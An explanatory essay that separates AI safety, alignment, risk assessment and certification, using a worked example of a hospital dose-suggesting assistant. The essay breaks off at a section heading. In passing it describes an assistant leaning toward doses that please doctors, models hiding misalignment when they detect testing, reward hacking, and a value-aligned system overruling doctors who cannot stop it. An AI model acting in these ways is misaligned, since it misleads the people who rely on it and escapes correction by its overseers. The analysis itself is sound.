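# AI safety, alignment, certification and risk assessment: what each term means and how they differ

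## The four terms and the questions they answer

AI safety, AI alignment, risk assessment and certification are four terms that researchers, companies and governments use when they discuss whether people can rely on an AI system. Safety concerns whether a system, as people use it, carries more risk of harm than they can accept. Alignment concerns whether the system pursues the goal that somebody chose for it. Risk assessment is a procedure for estimating how likely the system's possible harms are and how bad they would be. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. Most of these terms come from engineering and product standards and are older than modern AI, but "alignment" in this sense comes from a small group of researchers who worried about machines more intelligent than people. In everyday speech people often treat the four as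 interchangeable, and scholars disagree about whether to keep them distinct.

### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant that suggests drug doses. A doctor picks a drug, and the assistant reads the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines from the record and displays a suggested dose. The doctor accepts or changes it, and a pharmacist checks the order before a nurse gives the drug. This happens 200,000 times a year. A software company sells the assistant, which runs on a large language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce language) licensed from a separate AI developer.

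Is the assistant aligned? The company and the hospital both intend it to suggest the dose that the hospital's prescribing guidelines recommend. If it aims to do this, and has no tendency to please doctors by echoing the dose they seem to expect, it is aligned with that target. It still makes mistakes, because some records are out of date and it occasionally misreads a unit.

A risk assessment estimates how large a risk is. Before the launch, a hospital team estimated that one suggestion in 1,000 would be dangerously wrong, or 200 a year. The team expected doctors and pharmacists to catch 95% of these, leaving 10 that reach a patient, and expected one in ten of those to cause a serious injury. That comes to one serious injury a year, which is within the limit of two that the hospital's board had set. The board had accepted some risk because doctors working unaided also get doses wrong.

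Is it certified? Yes: an outside body examined the product and issued a certificate that it meets a standard for medical software.

Is it safe? Two years on, the assistant is not safe in this hospital. The staff have grown used to good suggestions and check them less carefully, so they now catch 70% of the dangerous errors. Although nobody has changed the software, 60 wrong doses a year reach patients and six patients are seriously injured, three times what the board accepted.

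These answers do not contradict one another. They would change if the invented facts were different. For example, an assistant with no certificate could be safe in a hospital whose pharmacists stayed alert.

### What kind of thing each term names

Safety is a condition of a system in use, and it can lapse, as it did in the hospital. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft product standards, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry on electrical energy storage in the IEC's online vocabulary, has almost the same wording and adds a note that people should decide case by case which risks are not tolerable. There are competing definitions, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that some uses of "safety" in AI may directly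 contradict the engineers' meaning.

Calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying what it is aligned with, and the possible answers differ a good deal, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger separates intent alignment, where a system behaves as somebody intends, from value alignment, where it acts in accordance with somebody's values. A translation app needs only to translate on request, but an agent that acts unprompted on a person's behalf may need a much closer fit with that person's values, because the person may be unable to take back the power it has been given. Krueger also separates alignment from ability, since a system can fail to do what people want because it does not know how. The misread units in the hospital are failures of ability. Alignment also comes in degrees.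 Krueger notes that no AI system has ever been perfectly aligned and that nobody knows how much alignment is enough.

A risk assessment is a procedure carried out at a particular time with the information available. ISO/IEC divide it into an analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates the risk, and an evaluation, which determines whether the risk exceeds the tolerable level. A thorough assessment of a dangerous machine is still a good assessment, and the hospital team's figure of 95% may have been reasonable when they chose it.

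Certification is the act of attestation by a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. The standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines "attestation" as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. If the software company attests to its own product, that is a "declaration", and work by a consultant whom the company hires and controls still counts as the company's own. The hospital is a second party because it wants to use the product, and the vocabulary has no special word for a second party's attestation. ISO does not issue certificates itself, so anyone who wants one must go to an external certification body, as ISO's web page *Conformity assessment* explains.

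Whether a system is safe or aligned therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone has checked, while risk assessment and certification are things that people do and sometimes get wrong. Krueger uses "assurance problem" for the question of whether anyone can tell that an attempt at alignment has succeeded. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence in a claim about a system. Krueger thinks this problem may be much harder than alignment because developers train models by trial and error instead of programming their goals, which makes it hard to find out what the goals are. Krueger adds that when companies call a model aligned, they mean only that it seems aligned to them. That is a sweeping charge from a critic of the companies, but even if it is wrong, a claim of alignment is still distinct from the evidence for it.

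### Harm, hazard, risk and tolerable risk

Harm is damage to people, property, institutions or the environment. ISO/IEC leave institutions off their list, while *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) includes them. The longer list seems right for AI, since a system that swamped a court with false filings would damage the court without injuring anyone. In the hospital, the harm might be internal bleeding after an overdose of a blood thinner.

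A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. An out-of-date weight in a patient's record is a hazard even on days when nobody uses it to prescribe medication.

Risk is how likely a harm is, combined with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break the likelihood down further, into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The hospital team's sum has much the same parts. It multiplied the number of suggestions, the share that are dangerously wrong, the share of those that the staff miss, and the share of missed errors that cause serious injury:

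200,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 serious injury a year

Two years later only one factor had changed, the share that the staff miss:

200,000 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.1 = 6 serious injuries a year

Tolerable risk is a level of risk that someone with the authority to decide has accepted in a given context. The board chose its limit of two injuries a year and could not have derived it by measuring the assistant. ISO/IEC tie such decisions to the current values of society and advise people to review them when better technology makes a lower risk affordable. The risk that remains after every safeguard is called the residual risk. Because some always remains, ISO/IEC warn in the guide that the public misreads "safe" as protection from all hazards, and they advise drafters to avoid the adjective where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering"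 instead of "safe floor-covering". People who write about AI have mostly not adopted this practice.

### Model, product, deployment and organisation

"The assistant is certified" doesn't specify what somebody certified. Requirements can apply to almost anything, and the examples in ISO/IEC's vocabulary include products, services, data, persons, organisations and claims. For AI, four objects matter most. The model is the trained language model, which the developer may license to thousands of other customers. The product, which the software company sells, is the model together with its instructions, a drug database, filters and a screen. The deployment is that product in use at one hospital, with its particular patients, staff and records. The organisation is a company or a hospital, with its procedures for testing, training staff and handling complaints.

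A true claim about one of these may reveal little about the others. If government testers publish an assessment of the language model, the hospital learns something about what the model can do, but not how carefully its own pharmacists read the screen. A certificate for the software company's quality procedures applies to the company rather than its product, which can still be poor even if the procedures are excellent.

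Writers in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in whole systems, make this point most strongly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, accepts that a model can be reliable but treats safety as a property of the broader system in which the model operates. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and dismisses claims that a component is safe as "merely technical artifice" when they are made without a context of use. That is too strong, because the hospital's risk calculation starts from the assistant's error rate. But the error rate was the same in the year when the risk was within the limit and in the year when it was three times the limit, so the error rate alone cannot show whether the assistant is safe.

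Alignment is more naturally a property of the model. *AI Safety* (2026) locates alignment failures in the way a model interprets and pursues a goal, and system-level failures in the software, permissions and oversight through which the model acts. The line between them moves, however, because an agent with its own guardrails can become one component of a larger system. For example, the dosing assistant is the whole system to the software company's engineers but only part of one to the hospital.

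A well-made claim states its object and its operating conditions, which are the users, tasks, environment and safeguards for which the claim holds. (Engineers call a formal description of these an operational design domain.) *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". To stay within two serious injuries a year, the hospital's staff must let no more than 20 of the 200 dangerous errors through. The hospital could then claim that the assistant is acceptably safe for its patients as long as doctors and pharmacists catch at least 90% of dangerous errors. It could have tested whether they did by planting false suggestions in a training exercise, which would have given it a chance to notice the catch rate falling towards 70%.

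### How the words shifted

The research field now called AI safety goes back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits them with analysing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) as a threat to humanity's existence. Around 2015, researchers who shared that worry adopted "AI safety" as a broader term that also covered problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger sees this as an effort to make the worry respectable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then gave the field a technical agenda of five problems, none of which requires a superintelligence: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), oversight that keeps up as systems grow, safe exploration, and robustness to conditions unlike those in training.

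The idea of alignment dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the term referred to the hard technical problem at the center of the worry about existential risk, the problem of how to build a system that people can safely delegate to and trust not to act against them. Many AI researchers thought it silly to talk about the goals of a machine.

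GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, changed their minds. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it did not follow instructions. To get the French word for "apple", a user had to know to type a list of English fruit names with their French translations, ending in "Apple" and an arrow, which the model would probably complete with "Pomme". Alignment techniques taught the model to act as though it wanted to follow instructions, which made it a product anyone could use. Researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want. Krueger objects that this differs from getting them to *want* to do what people want. Someone who hears that a chatbot is aligned, in the product sense, may wrongly think that somebody has solved the older problem. In an earlier forum post, *What does it mean for an AGI to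 be safe?*, a researcher who preferred "alignment" to "safety" had noticed the drift and feared that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill".

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In it, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

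"Security" suggests an attacker, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* reserves "safety" for unintended harm where there is no attacker. The institute's new name fits only part of its job under that usage. The ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) cites a warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and describes the institute as critical to dealing with those risks.

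The U.S. AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses "safety" only in the old name. In it, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", yet the centre's tasks included evaluating AI capabilities for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical-weapons risks, which many researchers would call safety work.

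The centre's name then lost the word "AI" too. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead, which the order defines by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Its official page lists the same tasks as the 2025 announcement, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). In November an Associated Press headline still called it a "U.S. center for AI safety" (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*).

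## What counts as a safe AI system

Safety engineering emerged around 1950 in response to the dangers of space flight and some weapons, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025). Its practitioners still define safety in several ways. ISO/IEC defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, puts little weight on probability and defines safety in *Safety-III* as "freedom from unacceptable losses as identified by the system stakeholders". In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf says the aim of safety is to prevent a system "from impacting its environment in ...".

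Whether the hospital's dosing assistant was safe depends on the definition. The hospital expected one serious injury in the first year, under the board's limit of two, so the assistant was safe in the ISO/IEC sense. In 1995 Leveson defined safety as "freedom from accidents or losses", which Ladkin quotes. By that definition the assistant was never safe, and neither were the doctors who worked without it. Under Leveson's newer definition, the stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. If they included patients' families, who listed every serious overdose as an unacceptable loss, an estimate of one a year would not satisfy them.

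Leveson distrusts the numbers because attempts to extend probability estimates to software, management and complex human decisions have been disappointing, according to Leveson's earlier book *Engineering a Safer World*. The hospital's experience supports this view, since its 95% figure was a guess about how people would behave, and they behaved differently. But without any numbers, a board could not compare the assistant with unaided doctors.

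### Somebody has to set the limit

All of these definitions except Leveson's from 1995 use a word that sets a limit ("tolerable", "unacceptable" or "undesirable"), but the limit can vary widely in strictness. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, takes this to mean that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled. Koopman illustrates different levels of safety by comparing poison, something non-toxic and something edible. A car that only meets the industry's definition corresponds to the middle level, non-toxic.

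According to ISO/IEC, people can base the limit on factors such as suitability for purpose and cost effectiveness, as well as society's current values. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) borrow the word "trans-scientific" from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to describe the question of how much risk to accept. Engineers can inform the decision but can't settle it, because it is partly moral and political. Khlaaf adds a difficulty specific to AI. Models fail in new and unpredictable ways, so it is hard to say in advance how much of each kind of failure would be tolerable.

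According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the customer usually decides which losses count and the government occasionally does, though insurers, user groups and professional societies may also have a say. A company that is free to build whatever it wants will consider its liability and the cost of accidents. Some losses are easy to miss. The list for a spacecraft that was to study an icy moon included deaths on Earth, lost scientific data, and the possibility that a later mission would find microbes from Earth and mistake them for native life. If the team had left out the last item, it could have called a contaminated spacecraft safe.

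A commenter on the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* objects to tying safety to standards in this way. If a metal rod in a car meets a safety standard, the commenter argues, the car would be exactly as safe with the same rod in a world where nobody had written the standard. The commenter agrees, though, that using the rod without a standard would be "quite dumb". The risk is the same in both worlds, since the rod breaks just as often. But calling the rod safe also means that it breaks rarely enough, and judging that requires a limit, written or not.

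The people who set a limit often don't bear the risk. The hospital's board chose two injuries a year for patients who had no vote. Automated vehicles raise a similar problem. Widen, of the University of Miami's law school, and a co-author at Carnegie Mellon University consider "safer than a human driver" a superficial test, partly because a vehicle could reduce total risk while shifting some of it onto particular people.

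### Which harms belong to AI safety

"AI safety" is also the name of a research field, and how that field is defined affects which harms people look for. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three conceptions of it. The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from building or using AI, from biased hiring software and leaked medical records to engineered pandemics. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause, such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and includes only research that uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks.

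Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would endorse the first conception if asked, but work with the second. They cite as an example Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which starts with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences and then says that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

They ask which conception would be the best one to have, rather than which is correct. They judge each one by whether it explains why the field's central research programmes belong together and whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

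They argue that the narrower conceptions fail the first test by excluding work that everyone regards as central. Researchers who study how models work inside, or how they respond to hostile inputs, mostly experiment on existing systems, and their methods are much the same whether the harm is large or small. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained them. The Engineering Conception leaves out theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, which is not engineering but has been part of the field from early on.

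For the second test, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects and chooses expert advisers only by how much each can do to prevent harm from AI. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering methods. They argue that any such restriction lowers the ranking of some useful projects and excludes some useful experts. They also worry that companies could take advantage of the Catastrophic Conception by talking about safety while resisting effective regulation.

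Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Safety Conception is not so broad that it is trivial, because it excludes a good deal of ethical work on AI. Research on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or on new forms of political representation does not primarily aim to reduce harm. A harder objection is that the Safety Conception includes both work on insulting chatbots and work on loss of control, so it does not help a funder choose between them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on catastrophes will come first if it has more merit as harm reduction, though they suspect that it does not. But people disagree about how to measure merit, especially when one project addresses a frequent small harm and another a tiny chance of extinction, and the Safety Conception does not resolve that disagreement.

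Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second test also favours the broad conception. They stipulate that the broad community ranks projects by merit alone, which no real funding body manages, and then compare it with communities they define as flawed. A narrow field does no harm if another field covers what it leaves out, just as heart surgeons do no harm by leaving broken legs to other doctors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini may be right that researchers on bias and privacy get too little of the money and attention, but they don't show how much harm this has caused.

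Their argument is stronger when applied to claims about systems than to the boundaries of a research field. McDermid and colleagues describe an early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which set thresholds in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and speeding up AI research. A model might stay below all four thresholds and still misread the units in a patient's record. If its developer called it "safe" on that evidence, a hospital could easily misunderstand the claim. Anyone who calls a system safe should therefore say which harms they mean, whatever they think the research field is for.

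### Accidents, attackers and slow harm

Suppose an intruder changes patients' weights in the hospital's records, and the assistant, working as designed, suggests overdoses. Is this a failure of safety or of security?

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* distinguishes safety from security by whether someone intends the harm. It gives the example of a message that random noise might garble. The sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the contents, which the recipient can recalculate to detect errors. An enemy could alter the message and attach a matching checksum, so guarding against one requires a code that depends on a secret key. On this view, the intruder is a security problem, and a weight that is merely out of date is a safety problem.

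Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from the world. Under these definitions, the intrusion involves both, because the intruder harms the records and the assistant's suggestions harm the patients. Khlaaf treats a security threat as one kind of hazard, so a security analysis can be part of a wider safety assessment. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* likewise counts intentional losses under safety.

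The two approaches treat misuse differently. A fraudster might ask a chatbot for a polite email about an overdue bill, then send it to a thousand pensioners with a link to a fake bank. This is not a security failure under the formal definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, because nobody has attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. It is not a safety failure under that paper's definition either, because the fraudster intended the harm. Khlaaf's approach covers this case, because the harm runs from the system to the world. ISO/IEC also tell the people who draft standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. They mention children and elderly people rather than criminals, but fraud is surely predictable too.

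The distinction between accidents and attacks is still useful for choosing defences. The hospital's estimated error rate doesn't predict what happens when an attacker finds the one input in 1,000 that fails and uses it every time. Khlaaf complains that AI developers have blurred the distinction by borrowing the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. A hospital told that a model has passed red teaming might wrongly conclude that the model can withstand an attack.

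An overdose is just as bad for the patient whether an intruder or a tired clerk caused it. It therefore seems best for "safe" to cover both attacks and accidents, and for anyone who has considered only accidents to say so.

Slow harm to institutions is harder to fit into a definition of safety. *Engineering a Safer World* defines an accident as an event that results in a loss, but some losses come without any particular event. If junior doctors at the hospital always use the assistant, they may never learn to work out a dose. Nobody is injured on any given day, yet after ten years the hospital may be unable to prescribe when the software is down. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI*, an early international expert report classed effects of this general kind as "systemic risks", separate from malicious use and malfunctions. Its examples included disruption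 of the labour market and the concentration of markets in a few firms.

Some slow harms can be measured and limited. Leveson argues that systems tend to drift towards higher risk as people look for cheaper ways of working, and that engineers can detect the drift with early indicators. The hospital, for example, could test its junior doctors once a year and decide in advance what score would be too low. Other slow harms have no agreed measure, and nobody has clear authority to set a limit on them. A company that calls its chatbot "safe for democracy" may well be describing something important, but nobody can check the claim until a legislature or some other body decides how much damage is too much.

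### Whether a model can be safe apart from its use

Leveson argues that the safety of machinery can't be judged apart from its surroundings. An engineer can measure the reliability of a valve on its own, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing about the plant around it. Similarly, a gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe even though the gun is just as reliable.

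Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make the same argument about AI models, mainly about misuse. Their chief example is the phishing email, which tricks people into visiting a malicious web page or opening a malicious attachment. The text of the email is usually ordinary, and the malicious part is the page or attachment, which the model has no access to. The model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also block many innocent users. Disinformation is similar. A model that refused to write anything false would still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

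They conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also recommend assessing marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

They allow for exceptions. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce it. They also say their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. It doesn't cover people's overreliance on flawed medical advice, where they think studying models makes sense.

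O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that the right place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is sensible, but it concerns where to intervene, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that training models to refuse is not useless. Someone could agree with O'Keefe on this and still hold that no one can tell whether a model is safe without knowing how it will be used.

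A more serious challenge is that some dangerous capabilities stay with the model wherever it is used. Suppose that a model could guide an untrained person through every step of making a dangerous virus. Its developer could filter requests and close suspicious accounts, but anyone who stole the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or downloaded them if the developer published them, would have the capability without those safeguards. McDermid and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework includes security controls to prevent such theft. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the information needed to make bioweapons was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. That claim is partly about what models could do in early 2024, and their argument from context, which depends on it, gets weaker as models become better at helping with laboratory work.

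According to McDermid and colleagues, a traditional safety engineer would not assess a model's risk without knowing its application. A model that can acquire resources and run more copies of itself might use those resources to produce pictures of cats or to look for signs of cancer. This reasoning has limits, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose the application. The operating conditions then include use by anyone, for any purpose, with no safeguards.

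This suggests which claims people can make about a model alone. "This model is safe" is incomplete, like "this valve is safe". "Nobody could use this model to make a dangerous virus" is complete because it covers every use, and if it is true, the model is safe in that respect wherever it is used. McDermid and colleagues list such "inability" arguments among those that other researchers have proposed for building safety cases. These arguments are difficult to support, since users can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and they no longer hold once models become capable enough. It is much easier to show that a model needs safeguards, because one convincing demonstration that it can do the dangerous thing is enough.

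Khlaaf proposes stating the conditions in which an AI system will operate. Makers of self-driving cars already do this, because a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in a storm. Aviation authorities similarly approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. For an AI system, the description would cover the application, the people involved, the points at which the system could be attacked or could pass on its effects, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the assets at stake. A general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, since the same hazard can have different causes and consequences in each.

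Assessing an AI system for each of its possible uses would require many assessments. McDermid and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an electric motor for cars, on which one of them advised. A car standard allows engineers to analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. But this motor could be used to drive each wheel separately, to drive only the back axle, or in several other arrangements, and covering them all was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. In practice, much of the assessment will fall to those who deploy the model, who know how it will be used but often know little about the model itself.

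### The assistant in a children's clinic

A children's clinic now buys the hospital's dosing assistant and uses it to make 20,000 suggestions a year. Children grow, so the weights in their records go out of date faster. Suppose that one suggestion in 250 is therefore dangerously wrong, instead of one in 1,000. The clinic has no pharmacist, and its doctors and nurses catch 80% of these errors. A quarter of the wrong doses that reach a child cause a serious injury.

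20,000 × 0.004 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 4 serious injuries a year

The hospital's board accepted two injuries in 200,000 suggestions, which would be 0.2 injuries a year at the clinic. The clinic has 20 times that many injuries with the same software. The clinic's board might well want a stricter limit for children.

If the software company's instructions say that the assistant is for adults, the clinic is outside the intended use. This does not entirely excuse the company, because a children's clinic is a predictable customer for dosing software, and ISO/IEC list age among the factors that make a consumer vulnerable. They rank safer design as the best remedy, followed by guards and protective devices, and put information for users last because people might not follow it. If the company only put a warning in the manual, the clinic's staff would need to catch 99% of dangerous errors to reduce injuries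 to 0.2 a year. If it instead redesigned the assistant to withhold a dose when the recorded weight was more than a month old, and this cut dangerous errors to one in 2,000, the staff would need to catch 92%, which is demanding but imaginable.

If the clinic replaces the missing pharmacist with a second AI system that checks the first, and both run on the same language model, they may misread the same units in the same way. Engineers call this a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using the concept to judge how strong the guardrails on AI systems are. A checker that catches 90% of dangerous errors in general could miss nearly all of the dangerous errors the first system makes.

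Finally, suppose the hospital retrains its staff and its serious injuries fall from six a year back to one. Over the same period, serious injuries at the clinic rise to four a year, from one before it bought the assistant. The total has fallen from seven to five, but only because the adults' gain is larger than the children's loss. Widen and the Carnegie Mellon co-author warn about this kind of shift, which a single limit for both places would hide.

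## What it means for a system to be aligned

Calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying with whom and with what. The hospital's dosing assistant could be aligned with the doctor using it, the patient, the hospital, the company that sells the software, or the developer of the language model inside it. It could also be aligned with that party's orders, wishes, needs or principles. All of these parties usually want the same dose, but when they don't, the assistant can't be aligned with all of them.

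Researchers often don't specify what they are trying to align or whose judgments should count. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) narrowed 37,260 abstracts from an archive of language technology research to 281 papers on whether AI systems behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators labelled each abstract with what the paper was trying to align, and the most common label was "underspecified". Some of those papers may specify it later in the text, since the annotators saw only titles and abstracts at that stage. But Dönmez and Falenska then read many of the papers and found that they also frequently failed to define the "whom", the population whose judgments were supposed to count.

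### Five targets at one bedside

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished five things that a system might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that these range from narrow tasks to broad and contested principles. All five can differ even for a single order at a hospital.

Suppose a man is in pain after an operation. His doctor asks the assistant for "the standard dose" of a strong painkiller, which is 10 mg. That morning a blood test showed that the man's kidneys are weak, so the drug will build up in his body, but the doctor has not seen the result.

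An assistant aligned with the doctor's instructions displays 10 mg, while one aligned with the doctor's intentions displays 5 mg. This is because the doctor means to follow the hospital's guidelines, which halve the dose for patients with weak kidneys.

Preferences are what people choose, or would choose. Engineers often infer them from past choices. Suppose a doctor habitually raises any low dose of a painkiller to 8 mg to avoid being woken at night by patients in pain. An assistant that had learned to predict what the doctor will accept would display 8 mg. Dönmez and Falenska count 75 papers that treat alignment as optimising for people's preferences, and observe that such work usually captures the values behind those preferences only indirectly, through ratings.

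A person's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they would choose it. The patient might do best on 3 mg with a second, milder drug, which neither he nor the doctor has thought of.

Finally, the man has told a nurse that he wants to be awake when his daughter visits, even if it hurts. An assistant aligned with the value that patients should decide about their own treatment does not display a dose until someone has asked him what he wants. Dönmez and Falenska distinguish values (broad goals that hold across situations) from norms (expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting) and from moral judgments about right and wrong. The pharmacist's check before a nurse gives the drug is a norm, and an assistant could follow every norm on the ward and still override what the patient cares about most.

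Each of these five assistants could truthfully be called "aligned". The answers would change again if the assistants were aligned with the hospital, which might have an interest in sending the man home early. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger worries that AI systems might end up aligned with companies that care about profit rather than people, or might inherit the selfishness and short-sightedness of whoever they are aligned with.

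The assistant that displays 5 mg is intent-aligned, and the one that waits for the patient's answer is value-aligned. Neither kind of alignment is always better. If a doctor means to poison a patient, an assistant that is intent-aligned with that doctor will help. A value-aligned assistant will refuse, but it will also overrule a good doctor whenever it is wrong about the values, and the doctor may have no way to stop it.

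### Trying and succeeding

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, gives the term "intent alignment" a more exact meaning. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he defined it as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do".

Suppose the hospital changed its guidelines last week but nobody has updated the assistant's drug database, so the assistant displays the old dose. It is trying to show the dose the hospital wants and is wrong about which dose that is, so by this definition it is still aligned. A conscientious human assistant could make the same mistake. An aligned assistant would also try to find out what the hospital wants, for example by asking the doctor when two guidelines conflict, though it might misjudge when a question is worth interrupting the doctor.

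People who worry about very capable systems leave competence out of the definition of alignment because they want a separate word for failures that greater ability won't fix. Suppose the assistant does tend to please doctors. Of its 200 dangerous errors a year, 190 come from out-of-date records and misread units, and 10 come from leaning towards the dose the doctor seems to expect. A more capable model might cut the 190 to 19, but it wouldn't reduce the other 10 and might add to them, because it would also be better at guessing what doctors expect.

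Christiano's definition separates what a system tries to do from how competently it does it, but it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. A system may not try to do what its training rewarded, just as plenty of people use contraception even though evolution "rewarded" human beings for having children. Very simple systems may not try to do anything. The definition also treats some important problems as matters of competence, such as how an AI could help people work out what they value or protect them from manipulation by other AIs. Someone who hears that alignment is going well might wrongly assume that work on these problems is going well too.

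Defining alignment by behaviour avoids the puzzle about motives. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a system misaligned when "its behavior diverges from what its developers or users intended". That includes both a model that lies to serve some deeper goal and one that misses the context and advises a person to walk to the car wash, instead of driving, to avoid traffic. Christiano would call the car-wash advice a failure of competence.

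The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly divides the development of trustworthy systems into defining the system's purpose, building it, and assessing whether it "works as specified". Engineers can test for all of this. But the agenda also calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may "conceal misalignment". This makes sense only if misalignment is more than the behaviour testers see.

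The number of suggestions that count as misaligned can depend heavily on whether we judge by behaviour or by motive. Suppose the assistant's tendency to please doctors also produces 3,000 correct suggestions a year, because the doctor happened to expect the correct dose. Judging by behaviour, and counting only dangerous errors, gives 200 misaligned suggestions a year, while judging by motive gives 3,010, including the 3,000 correct ones.

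A hospital deciding whether to renew the assistant's contract might reasonably care only about the 200. The other 3,000 matter when circumstances change. If inexperienced doctors start work, their expectations will be wrong more often, which will make the assistant's suggestions wrong more often too, although nobody could have predicted this from its record.

### Misalignment as a hidden property

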